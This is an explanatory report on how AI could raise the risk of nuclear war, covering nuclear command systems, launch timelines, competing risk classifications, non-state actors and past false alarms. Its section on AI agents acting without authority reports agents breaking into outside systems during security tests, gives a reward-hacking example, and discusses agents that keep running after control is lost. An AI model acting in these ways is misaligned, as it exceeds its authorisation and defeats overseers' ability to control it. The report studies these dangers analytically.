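# How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, and the part non-state actors could play

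## Nuclear command systems, and where AI enters them

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the risk of nuclear war in two ways. Nuclear-armed states are adding AI to the systems that warn of attack and inform their leaders, and to the conventional forces that operate alongside their nuclear forces. Non-state groups are also gaining access to AI, and some might use it to seek a nuclear weapon or to draw nuclear-armed states into war with each other.

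Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including about 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The count became harder to make in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty under which Washington and Moscow declared their deployed strategic forces, expired without a replacement.

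### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the attacker believes the victim could still retaliate after being attacked. The ability to do this after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability.

If one state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, the rival could not credibly threaten to retaliate. In a crisis, the rival would have a reason to fire its weapons before it lost them. The stronger state could foresee this, which would give it a reason to strike first. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither gains by striking first.

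States protect their second strike mostly by hiding and moving their weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, describes mobile missile launchers and submerged missile submarines as the elements most likely to survive. Missiles in silos are easier to target because their locations are fixed and known to the other side.

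To retaliate after a nuclear strike, a country needs its command system to survive as well as its weapons. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reports from secondary sources that China's command posts are in hardened underground, road-mobile or airborne facilities. India's cabinet committee on security approves alternative chains of command for a retaliatory strike. Both countries declare a policy of no first use, although India reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a major biological or chemical attack. Their deterrence therefore depends almost entirely on being able to retaliate.

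### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. US doctrine uses "nuclear command and control" (NC2) for the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 for the equipment and procedures used to exercise it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many non-nuclear networks and sensors feed into them.

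Nuclear-armed states differ in who can authorise nuclear use. In the United States, the president alone can do so. In India, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can. In China, the Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, holds the authority, and its orders would probably bypass the regional joint commands and go straight to the launch units.

The best-documented sequence is the American response to a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which take about thirty minutes to arrive.

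1. **Detection.** A missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes after launch. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, puts the first detection of the hot exhaust by a US infrared satellite at about one minute after launch. Ground radars pick up the missiles later in their flight.
2. **Assessment.** Crews in early-warning centres decide whether the signals show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading, and report up the chain of command.
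3. **Decision.** The president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. As the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes it, they give him an assessment of the attack, and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains his options for retaliation. They advise. The authority to order a launch is his, and no second person has to agree.
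4. **Order.** The military transmits the order within minutes. The president cannot countermand it afterwards if the warning turns out to be false, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, points out.
5. **Execution.** Crews launch the missiles.

Estimates of the time available differ, mainly over how long the launch takes. A separate account by the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives two minutes for launching ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes of the half hour for everything before the launch. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence magazine, allows five minutes for the launch and so 25 for the rest. The president has much less time than that, because detection, assessment and the effort to reach him use up part of it. Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer who became a disarmament specialist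 at Princeton, estimated in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have ten minutes at most.

The hurry comes from launch on warning, a policy of firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads land. The US government calls this "launch under attack", and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The idea arose because missile silos were vulnerable. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents, cites a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that describes "fire on warning" as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles that could hit the silos before the ICBMs could launch. The Carter and Reagan administrations then wrote the option into the US war plan.

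Supporters of launch on warning argue that it removes the incentive to attack the silos, because they would be empty when the warheads arrived. Critics object that it asks a president to start a nuclear war on evidence from sensors, which have given false alarms in the past. This concern led Congress to order a study of ways to give the president more time. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which conducted the study, also noted that if an adversary did use nuclear weapons, the pressure to respond quickly could itself lead to a bad decision. Submarines weaken the case for haste, since those at sea would survive an attack on the silos and could retaliate hours or days later.

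Most nuclear-armed states do not operate on this timeline. China is thought to store the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, so those weapons could not be launched within minutes, but this may be changing. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026, and they cite a US assessment that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. China is also building an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda interpret these changes as an effort to strengthen China's second-strike capability, but the same equipment would make launch on warning possible.

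Nor does every nuclear decision begin with a missile warning. In some crises leaders would have days or weeks, as Shanahan notes, and much of nuclear command is routine work that goes on in peacetime. US doctrine lists five functions:

- force management (assigning, training, maintaining and supplying the forces)
- planning for the use of the weapons
- situation monitoring
- decision-making
- force direction, meaning the implementation of a decision

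AI in the first three could shape what a president hears in the fourth, without any machine taking part in the conference itself.

### Which kinds of AI matter

"AI in nuclear command" can mean very different machines, and they fail in different ways.

Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. It does not learn, and the same input always produces the same output, so people can inspect the rules. The danger lies in situations the engineers did not foresee. US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. The best-known example closer to the launch itself is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for getting launch orders out even if an attack had killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, cited it in *Nukes and AI*, an episode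 of the ChinaTalk podcast, as evidence that the question of machines in nuclear command is decades old.

Engineers train a classifier by showing it many labelled examples instead of writing a rule for each case. The classifier adjusts its parameters until its answers match the labels, and it then gives new inputs a score for each category. Early warning is an obvious use for classifiers. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Somebody has to choose the score at which the software discards a track. A strict setting removes more false alarms but also raises the chance of discarding the track of a real missile.

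Similar methods could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot odd readings that point to a broken sensor. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for a more ambitious tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections analysts might miss. This tool would help assess possible threats as well as detect them. Whether a launch is a threat depends on the political and military context, and Agahi doubts that AI systems would have enough of that context.

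Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it. Around the nuclear enterprise, they are used for analysis and office work. The US national laboratories that design and maintain the warheads use OpenAI models, which Saalman lists under stockpile management and security. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects to apply generative AI to 15 uses, including command and control, decision support and software development.

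Shanahan considers language models a more immediate risk than their distance from the weapons suggests. An analyst might use one to summarise reports, and the summary might become part of a broader assessment that informs nuclear planning, without anyone recording that a model wrote part of it. He also judged the models of September 2025 too brittle for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Models have improved a good deal since then, but his concern about hidden influence still applies, because even an accurate summary leaves things out.

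Agents are AI systems, now usually built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs, searching files and sending messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. An agent's mistake can therefore have real-world effects before anyone reads its output. The public examples are near NC3 but not in it. Saalman reports US work on AI pilots, such as the one that flies the Valkyrie combat drone, for aircraft that could support nuclear platforms, though these pilots control aircraft rather than office networks. Shanahan expects the military to adopt software agents for operations and intelligence analysis, and he wants strict human-defined limits on them before they come anywhere near nuclear command, "if ever".

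### How far integration had gone by 2026

The best public accounts from 2026 agree that AI had entered the systems around nuclear command, but differ on how much that matters. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who wrote on AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was putting its AI effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work. They named one area where nuclear integration continued, the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

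Three months later, Isabelle Williams expressed more concern in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She wrote that AI was already moving into applications across the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The two accounts can be reconciled because Scharre and Depp were describing the Pentagon's priorities, while Williams was considering every system that could influence a leader's view of a crisis, including systems bought for conventional war. Her article does not list the nuclear systems that contain AI, and her examples of use come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

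Kristensen and Korda take a middle position. They consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems, but say its main role is assumed to be in support (predictive maintenance, training simulators, routine monitoring of forces), not in launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. This remains an assumption because no government has published the information needed to settle it.

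All this is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim, in September 2025, that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since SIPRI counts a program that predicts when a radio will need repair as "in NC3", while Shanahan might not count it as direct integration. Even so, his claim looks too strong. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of opportunities to adopt it in the nuclear systems architecture. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command networks also casts doubt on Shanahan's claim. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI is central to the part of that strategy called "make sense",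 which sorts and analyses incoming data for commanders, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with the other command networks.

*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical New Republic article from June 2026, uses government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering the systems used to predict a nuclear launch. Such records are good evidence of what the military wants to buy, but much weaker evidence of what is in service.

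The record is even thinner outside the United States. Saalman compared China, India and the United States and found by far the most official material for the United States, with China a distant second. An Indian defence ministry report of 2022 on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian officials declined to discuss the subject with her. She had to draw much of her survey from technical journals, media and industry reports, and in some entries she writes only that AI "may have been" integrated. Even the American record is incomplete, because Washington published no nuclear posture review in 2025.

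Public evidence makes it fairly certain that AI is used in maintenance, simulation and intelligence work, and likely that its use in warning and decision support is at least planned. No public account describes a current AI system with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Washington and Beijing have both affirmed that people should keep that decision. Because there is so much secrecy, the lack of a public account is only modest evidence that no such system exists.

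### Non-state actors

A non-state actor is a person, group or company that does not act on a state's orders. The term covers actors with little in common beyond that:

- **Terrorist groups** use violence against civilians for political or religious ends. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also taken an interest in nuclear weapons.
- **Armed groups that hold territory**, such as the Houthis in Yemen, can tax a population, run workshops and keep stocks of missiles and drones. Their resources are closer to a small state's than to those of a terrorist cell.
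- **Criminal groups** work for money. They matter here as smugglers and hackers, and as sellers to anyone who pays.
- **Individuals and insiders** range from a lone hacker to an employee of a nuclear facility or an AI company. An insider already has the access that an outsider would have to win, and may act alone or for one of the groups above.
- **Companies** develop most advanced AI, largely outside direct government control. A firm that fills a defence ministry's order is acting for the state in that piece of work, and the same firm is a non-state actor when it sells to the public or releases a model for anyone to download.

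State sponsorship makes it harder to distinguish state from non-state actors, because support comes in degrees. A government may give a group money, weapons, training or intelligence, or pick its targets, and outsiders can usually see the weapons long before they can prove who gave the orders. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court did not attribute the rebels' conduct to the United States, because it lacked proof that the US government had effective control of the operations in question. By the definition used here, too, a group that a state supplies but does not direct remains a non-state actor.

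A state-sponsored group's drones or software may reflect its sponsor's skill, so the group's abilities are poor evidence of what an unsponsored group could do. A government attacked by such a group may not wait for proof of who gave the orders. If it holds a nuclear-armed sponsor responsible, the group's attack becomes a crisis between states.

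## Ways of classifying the risks

If a non-state group starts a crisis and one government misjudges another's part in it, analysts could correctly list the crisis under either terrorism or miscalculation, depending on whether they sort by who started it or by what went wrong. Published classifications of AI and nuclear risk also differ in what they sort by, so an event can have its own heading in one work and no place in another.

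### What the published classifications sort by

Some authors separate the fault in an AI system from the harm that follows. *AI and International Security*, which Puscas wrote for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in 2023, divides the risks this way into two clusters. Risks of the technology cover attacks on a system, mistakes by the people who work with it, and failures that come from how engineers build and train it. Risks to global security cover miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.

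Puscas defines miscalculation as acting on a wrong interpretation of an adversary or a military situation. Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a conflict. It is intentional if a state knowingly crosses a threshold, accidental if it results from a misstep or the incorrect use of a weapon, and inadvertent if a state acts deliberately without realising that the other side will see the act as crossing a threshold. Proliferation includes the spread of both weapons of mass destruction and AI software.

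A hypothetical incident shows how the clusters connect. A surveillance drone's navigation software fails over a cluttered landscape near a contested border. The drone strays into the neighbouring country at a tense moment, and the neighbour mistakes it for an attack. The software failure belongs to the technology cluster, and the neighbour's reaction belongs to the security cluster.

This classification suits Puscas's purpose, which was to prepare for talks between governments on confidence-building measures across all military AI, but it is too coarse for a study of nuclear war. It includes nuclear risks only as one example of escalation, and a case in which a leader misreads a rival and then escalates fits under two headings.

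McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, made a similar split for nuclear forces alone. They wrote for the US State Department and considered the United States, Russia and China. The causes they list are technical problems with AI, problems in how people use it, and leaders' difficulty in judging how AI has changed the military balance. These can lead to three outcomes:

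- nuclear mission failure, meaning an attempt to use nuclear weapons that does not succeed
- accidental or unauthorised nuclear use
- escalation by a leader's decision, whether or not the leader understands the situation

A single fault can have opposite effects. If the biometric lock on a weapons store malfunctions, it could keep out a crew with valid orders or let in someone without orders.

McDonnell and colleagues include mission failure among the risks, even though a bomb that never arrives kills nobody, because the intended victim would learn that its enemy had been willing to strike but had failed. The victim would then have a strong reason to destroy the enemy's weapons before a second attempt.

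Their category of leaders' decisions is harder to defend. It includes both a president who wrongly believes that an enemy is attacking his nuclear command system and one who correctly concludes that nuclear use is his least bad option. They are grouped together because AI affects both through the information they receive. But better information might stop the mistaken president and only confirm the other's choice.

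McDonnell and colleagues also list four ways in which AI could lower the risk. It could help keep weapons safe and out of the wrong hands, make retaliatory forces harder to find or disable, give leaders more time to decide, and help calm a crisis. In five other areas, including missile defence and the performance of non-nuclear forces, they think the effect could go either way. They recall an old research programme that tried to predict the risk of war from whether the weapons of the day favoured attack or defence. Scholars largely abandoned it because they could not agree which weapons favoured which. Barbed wire, for example, protects a defender but also helps an attacker hold captured ground. For the same reason, it makes little sense to classify AI systems themselves as safe or dangerous.

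Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for SIPRI, sort by how AI affects deterrence. They distinguish three dimensions:

- AI in NC3 systems
- AI's effect on the nuclear balance, including whether a state can still trust its second-strike capability
- AI in non-nuclear weapons, which could attack another state's command systems

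They judge harm by the effect on strategic stability, which they define as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. By this definition, an arms race is a harm in itself. They also include states without nuclear weapons, which might use AI to disrupt a stronger rival's forces.

This approach is useful for arms control, because governments can only limit systems they can name, but less so for tracing how a war would start. AI in an early-warning network could raise a false alarm, or it could work so well that a government feels able to adopt launch on warning.

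*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from interviews with 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Interviewees most often raised the risks of new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new pathways to nuclear use, and a greater danger of nuclear proliferation and terrorism. They also saw opportunities for more reliable warning, more resilient deterrence and better arms control. Shaw and colleagues stress that this is not a consensus view. The number of experts who mention a danger is also weak evidence of how large it is.

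Their study focused more on how adversaries might exploit commercial technology than on AI taking control of weapons or on uplift to weak actors, meaning what AI would let them do that they couldn't do without it. But several interviewees worried that AI could make it easier to enrich uranium, and this concern became part of one of the three main risks.

James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, classifies the risks by whether a conflict escalates through accidental, inadvertent or catalytic escalation. Puscas drew partly on his work for her definitions of accidental and inadvertent escalation. In catalytic escalation, a third party deliberately sets two states against each other.

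*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025) illustrates AI-driven escalation with two fictional conflicts over Taiwan. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel in 2030. AI systems on both sides classify the other side's responses as hostile, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the other, the AI system on a US warship mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance swarm for an attack and fires first. Chinese AI systems recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the people in charge fully understand what has happened.

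These stories show that such a chain of events is imaginable, but not how likely it is. The second also requires China to let a nuclear decision proceed faster than its leaders can understand it, although Beijing has affirmed that people should control that decision.

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. It names arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed as more realistic dangers. Machine speed here refers mainly to manoeuvring hypersonic weapons with AI-enabled guidance, which could cut a leader's decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

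Arms racing and machine speed are better understood as conditions that raise the risk of nuclear war than as ways for one to begin. An arms race makes governments afraid, and a short warning makes leaders hurry, but something still has to go wrong or someone has to choose to use the weapons. The essay also contains little about failures in nuclear warning systems, although a false alarm could mislead even a president who would never consider letting a machine decide.

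### Where they agree, and what they leave out

In the table, "yes" means that a work gives the subject a category or a substantial part of one.

| Work | Failures in nuclear systems | Misjudging an adversary | Deliberate nuclear use | Spread of nuclear weapons | Non-state actors | Ways AI could lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puscas | Yes | Yes | Yes, as intentional escalation | Yes | Yes | No |
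| McDonnell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Su and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shaw and colleagues | In passing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johnson (three types of escalation) | Yes | Yes | No | No | As third parties | No |
| AI Frontiers | No | Yes | Partly, through arms racing | No | No | No |

All six cover misjudgement, and most discuss failures in nuclear systems at length. They disagree most about the spread of nuclear weapons. McDonnell and colleagues left out proliferation, nuclear terrorism and arms racing because they thought these subjects "intersect with AI only obliquely". That judgement was easier to make when they did their research, between October 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT was available. By 2025, Shaw and colleagues were hearing serious concern about AI and uranium enrichment from interviewees who also emphasised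 how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons programme.

### Four pathways

The classification used here sorts by how nuclear use comes about. It has four pathways:

- **Accident:** a malfunction or operator error in nuclear forces, warning or command systems starts, or could start, nuclear use.
- **Miscalculation:** a leader wrongly judges an adversary's intentions, capabilities or actions, and no malfunction in nuclear systems is the cause. Inadvertent escalation is one form of this, in which one side reads the other's deliberate non-nuclear acts as a threat to its nuclear forces.
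- **Deliberate use:** a leader with a broadly correct view of the situation chooses to use nuclear weapons, or threatens to.
- **Nuclear proliferation:** nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, spread to states or groups that lack them.

An event is an accident if a nuclear system malfunctioned or one of its operators made an error. Otherwise, it is a miscalculation if the leader was wrong about the adversary, and deliberate use if the leader was broadly right. Proliferation comes at an earlier stage than the other three. It adds a state or group that could use a bomb but has not yet done so.

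This classification is useful because the pathways call for different remedies. Better-tested sensors would help prevent accidents, but they would not restrain a leader who has correctly concluded that he is about to lose his missiles.

Each pathway can begin with a state or with a non-state actor, which gives eight combinations. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Pathway | A state takes the first step | A non-state actor takes the first step |
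|---|---|---|
| Accident | A military's new warning software mistakes a harmless object for a missile | A criminal group's malware spreads into a warning network and causes a false alarm |
| Miscalculation | A state strikes a conventional command post, and its enemy thinks the target was its nuclear forces | An armed group attacks a nuclear-armed state, which wrongly blames a rival government |
| Deliberate use | A state becomes able to find its rival's missiles, and the rival threatens to use them first | An armed group damages a state's nuclear forces, and the state makes a nuclear threat to deter its rivals from taking advantage |
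| Nuclear proliferation | A government uses AI in a secret weapons programme | A terrorist group uses AI in an attempt to obtain a weapon |

These definitions are narrower than the words' everyday meanings. Johnson's 2030 conflict opens with an accidental collision at sea, but it counts here as miscalculation, because the collision involves no nuclear system and the war grows out of each side's misreading of the other. If an officer launched a missile without orders, that would count as an accident, because the controls against unauthorised launch would have failed.

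Arms racing and shorter decision times don't have their own rows because they can make several of the pathways more likely. The diffusion of military AI, meaning the spread of militarily useful AI to more actors, is also separate from nuclear proliferation, because a militia that acquires targeting software is no closer to having a nuclear weapon. Puscas puts the two under one heading.

### Why catalytic war is not a fifth pathway

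A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party deliberately sets off between two states. Johnson treats catalytic escalation as a separate type, so it would be a natural addition to the list.

Treating catalytic war as a fifth pathway would count the same cases twice, because the third party cannot order either state to fire and can only lead a government to do so along one of the pathways above. If it corrupted a warning network so that it falsely reported missiles, the result would be an accident. If it faked evidence that one state had attacked the other, the result would be a miscalculation. If it damaged a state's nuclear forces, that state's leader might correctly see the danger from a rival and choose to make a nuclear threat. A group that already had a bomb could set it off and leave the victim to guess whose it was, which would combine proliferation with miscalculation.

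Catalytic war also differs from the non-state column of the table. A war is catalytic if a third party intended to cause it, and that third party could be a state. If a criminal group's malware set off a false alarm by chance, the group would have caused an accident without intending a war. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly treats intent as one dimension of a risk, and maps the steps from hazard to harm separately.

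There is a case for Johnson's approach, because a third party creates a separate problem. Someone has to expose the deception or identify the culprit before the two states act. This report's classification accounts for that by recording who took the first step. Researchers who ignore third parties can miss the danger altogether. McDonnell and colleagues mention it only once, when they cite the analyst Mark Fitzpatrick's scenario of a malevolent third party interfering with warning systems.

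### Three cases on the boundaries

Suppose a technical fault cuts an early-warning centre off from several sensors. An AI system reports that an attack is likely, and the president believes it and orders retaliation. McDonnell and colleagues give a very similar example and classify it as escalation by a leader's decision. This report classifies it as an accident, because the president was misled about the adversary only by the warning system's error. Several of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees worried about this general problem, which their report calls "good decisions based on bad information".

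Classifying a nuclear war triggered by a false alarm as an accident risks hiding the role of human decisions. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, but the Soviet Union did not retaliate. Whether a false alarm leads to retaliation depends on the people who receive it, including how readily they trust a machine.

A small difference in the facts can also change how a case is classified. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who asks an AI system whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". In the system, "likely" means a probability above 50 percent, so it answers yes, but the leader takes the answer to mean something closer to certainty. A launch based on that misunderstanding would be a miscalculation, because the system worked as designed.

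False data from an outsider is harder to classify, because "accident" sounds wrong for something done on purpose. The classification depends on where the data goes. If an outsider feeds false tracks into a warning network and the network reports an attack, that is an accident, because a nuclear system has malfunctioned, even though someone caused the malfunction. The table records the outsider as having taken the first step. If the outsider instead sends the president a fake recording of a trusted adviser over an ordinary phone, that is a miscalculation, because every nuclear system is working properly and the president has misjudged the adversary. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since an attacker could do both at once and an investigation might take months to establish which deception mattered.

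A government might build a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically when it detects an attack. Adopting the system is a deliberate nuclear threat, meant to deter attack. If the system then fires by mistake, the launch is a separate event and counts as an accident. A launch in response to a real attack would count as deliberate use, because the leaders made that choice in advance.

McDonnell and colleagues describe a similar combination without a machine. A state that is falling behind in AI might "spring-load" its nuclear forces, leaving lower-level commanders little choice but to fire if attacked. Its leaders would have thought this policy through, but it would also raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. However, if every side understood the danger, they might all act more cautiously.

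The AI Frontiers author would regard the automatic version as far-fetched, and has good arguments. There is no data from real nuclear wars to train such a system on, an enemy could try to manipulate its inputs, and political leaders do not like to give up their most important decision. But the article goes too far in suggesting that giving AI this decision is something leaders "would never have considered anyway". The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which, according to McDonnell and colleagues, reportedly still allows for some automated operations. Full delegation to AI looks unlikely, but that history is a good reason to keep the case in the classification.

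### AI agents acting without authority

The last hard case for any classification is an AI agent that acts outside its instructions, because it is unclear whether to treat the agent as an actor or a malfunction. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in their security tests had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation.

Puscas notes that an AI system can, without malfunctioning, take actions that differ greatly from what a commander would have chosen. One cause is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well on its task without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a target-recognition system that earns a reward for each military truck it detects might learn to circle a small area and count the same truck repeatedly. Chin similarly distinguishes risks that arise because a model fails at something people want from risks that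 arise because it succeeds at something they do not want. An agent that breaks into a computer network without permission is an example of the second kind.

There are also reasons to treat the agent as an actor. It chooses its steps according to what it finds and, unlike a faulty radar, may try another route if one is closed. People who defend a network against an agent therefore need to prepare for it much as they would for a human intruder. Chin places humans and AI systems at opposite ends of a range, with many degrees of autonomy in between.

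When classifying nuclear risks, it works better to treat an AI agent's misbehaviour as a malfunction and attribute the first step to whoever was running the agent. If a military's agent exceeded its instructions inside a nuclear command system, that would be an accident that began with a state. If a company's agent broke into a foreign government's network during a crisis, and that government mistook the intrusion for a rival's attack, that would be a miscalculation that began with a non-state actor. It would be catalytic war only if someone had meant to start a war. The main argument for this rule is that governments can regulate, warn or punish a company or a state, and can demand that it test its agents or switch them off, but they have no comparable power over the agent itself.

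The rule works only if an operator could still have stopped the agent. If an agent kept running after everyone had lost control of it, the company that started it would still bear some responsibility, but neither column of the table would describe the case well.

A government under attack might not be able to apply the rule anyway. It would see an intrusion coming from a rival's territory but have no quick way to tell whether a person had ordered it. The rival might truthfully say that an AI agent had acted on its own, but a government that had ordered the attack could say the same.

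## Accident: false alarms and failures in warning and command systems

No country has yet launched a nuclear weapon by accident, but warning systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening. Accidents, as defined in the previous section, start with a malfunction or operator error in a nuclear system. There are three main kinds:

- **A technical false alarm** is a warning system's report of an attack that does not exist. The cause may be a broken part, or a working sensor that picks up something harmless. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland caught echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack.
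- **An unauthorised launch** is one without a valid order, which happens because the codes, locks or procedures that should prevent it have failed.
- **An operator error** is a mistake by someone who handles the weapons or runs the systems around them. In 2007 the US Air Force accidentally moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one base to another.

These kinds can overlap, since an operator's mistake can cause a false alarm, but they need different safeguards. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Locks and codes can help prevent unauthorised launches, but they cannot stop a leader who believes a false alarm, because the leader's order to launch would be valid.

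Authors use "accidental" differently. Podvig's *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) applies it to a launch prompted by a false alarm or misread warning data. McDonnell and colleagues, as noted earlier, would class such a launch as a leader's decision.

### The alarms of 1979, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that collects warning data, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs.

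NORAD had been testing a program that simulated a Soviet strike, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the live display. Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, repeats that account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects it using declassified documents, which show that NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

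NORAD officers thought almost from the start that the warning was probably false. After six minutes, the satellites that would have detected the missiles' hot exhaust had still not confirmed an attack, and the alert ended.

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system falsely reported several missiles launched from the United States. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told the higher command centre. He later said that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today recounts.

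Sunlight reflected off clouds probably caused the false alarm. Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to prevent false signals, since the atmosphere would absorb stray light before it reached the satellite. But near the autumn equinox the sun lined up with the American missile fields, and the shallow angle allowed clouds to reflect sunlight into the satellite's view. This explanation is a reconstruction from Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, not an official finding.

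Podvig gives reasons to doubt the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In peacetime, the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership had activated it with a preliminary command. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because an alarm like his could have started that sequence during a very tense period.

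Russia may have less of that protection now. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks that the basic procedure has probably not changed, and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

According to the Arms Control Association, a large weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway on 25 January 1995 looked on Russian radar like the start of an American attack. The radar had detected a real rocket, so the fault differed from the one in 1979, but the incident still counts as an accident here because the warning system mistook a harmless object for a weapon.

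PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reviews four false alarms and reports that in three of them, the decision not to respond came after satellites showed no massive attack. Forden and colleagues even say that the most important function of the US warning satellites has been to assure leaders that nobody has launched missiles. But in the fourth case, in 1983, sunlight triggered a false satellite warning, which shows why satellites cannot be the only check. In each case, it helped to have evidence from a source that did not share the fault.

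### How AI could add failures

AI could make some of these faults more likely and weaken the checks that caught them.

**A classifier has no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from**, because no country has ever come under one. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every day so far, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier would recognize a real attack. Engineers can use data from test launches and conventional missile attacks, such as Iraq's Scud launches in the 1991 Gulf War, all of which US satellites reportedly detected. For a large nuclear attack they have to rely on simulations, and a classifier trained on simulations learns the assumptions built into them about how the enemy would attack.

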